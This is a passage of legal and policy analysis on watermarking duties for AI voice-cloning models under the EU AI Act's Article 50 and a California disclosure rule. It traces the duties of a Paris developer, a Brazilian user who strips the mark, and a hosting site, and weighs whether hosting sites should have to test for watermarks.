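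The Brazilian user's edit doesn't automatically put the team in breach. Providers are responsible for the system as they put it on the market, and this team's system marked its output. A regulator could still argue that a mark was never robust if deleting one line removes it. The team's best answer would be that no proven alternative existed for its model.

France's market surveillance authority could investigate on its own initiative or after a complaint from anyone. Fines under Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but for small companies the limit is the lower of the two. If the team's turnover was €400,000, it could be fined at most €12,000. Read literally, the rule would set the limit at zero for a start-up with no revenue. The authority can also order corrections, which may matter more to such a company than a fine.

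The user's duties depend on what he does next. The AI Act requires providers to add marks but doesn't forbid users to remove them. If he makes jokes for friends in São Paulo, he has no duties under European law. If he sells a voice app to customers in Spain, he becomes the provider of a new system and has to mark its output. If he makes an advert for a French audience with a cloned celebrity voice, he has to disclose that the voice is artificial. If he steals someone's savings over the phone in Brazil, police there can pursue him for fraud, and the missing watermark hardly affects the case.

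| Who | Main duty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Paris team, as published | Mark the audio, offer a detector and take precautions against sexual deepfakes | French market surveillance authority |
| Paris team, if it had published only weights | Probably none under Article 50, though the EU encourages marking | Nobody |
| User who clones voices privately in Brazil | Obey Brazil's laws on fraud and personal rights | Brazilian police and courts |
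| User who sells an app in the EU | Mark the app's audio and offer a detector | Authorities in the EU countries where he sells it |
| American hosting site | From January 2027, not knowingly offer systems that lack California's required disclosures | California's public lawyers |

Storing the files does not by itself give the hosting site a marking duty under Article 50. The French authority could still use its general product-safety powers to seek the removal of a listing that breaks EU law. If the Brazilian user uploads his edited copy under the title "watermark removed", the site would find it hard to claim ignorance under California's new rule, though it could argue that the system is exempt because so few people use it. The site has nothing to remove if he keeps the copy on his own computer.

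### Should hosting sites have to check?

The case for giving hosting sites a legal duty is mainly practical. A few large sites distribute models from thousands of developers, some of them anonymous or in countries where regulators have little reach. A site can act on the day a model is released, before many copies exist, and can remove modified versions that the original developer can't control. It may also be the only company involved that has lawyers and a steady income.

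Checking for a watermark need not cost much either. Suppose a site generated some clips with each of 10,000 speech models and ran each publisher's detector on them. At two minutes per model and $3 an hour for a processor, the computing would cost about $1,000. Staff time would cost more, because many models need their own software and manual setup, but a site could reduce that work by requiring publishers to supply a working test.

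One objection is that a test of the published code shows only what the model does before a user edits it. Strict sites could also push developers towards less careful ones, where researchers and patients would have a harder time finding safe files. A site that feared penalties might delete any speech model it didn't understand, including fixed-voice models, old research models and tools for building detectors. A university team adding a neglected language might give up over demands that a large company could easily meet.

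The word "knowingly" in California's law reduces these problems, but it may also leave a site that never tests models safer from liability than one that tests carefully, because the first site knows less. A rule could avoid this by requiring a fixed, modest procedure: publishers state whether the output carries a mark, the site runs a standard test and displays the result, and staff respond to specific complaints. That seems easier to justify than a duty to remove every unmarked model. It would let companies choose a model with a working watermark and expose developers who promise one that doesn't work.
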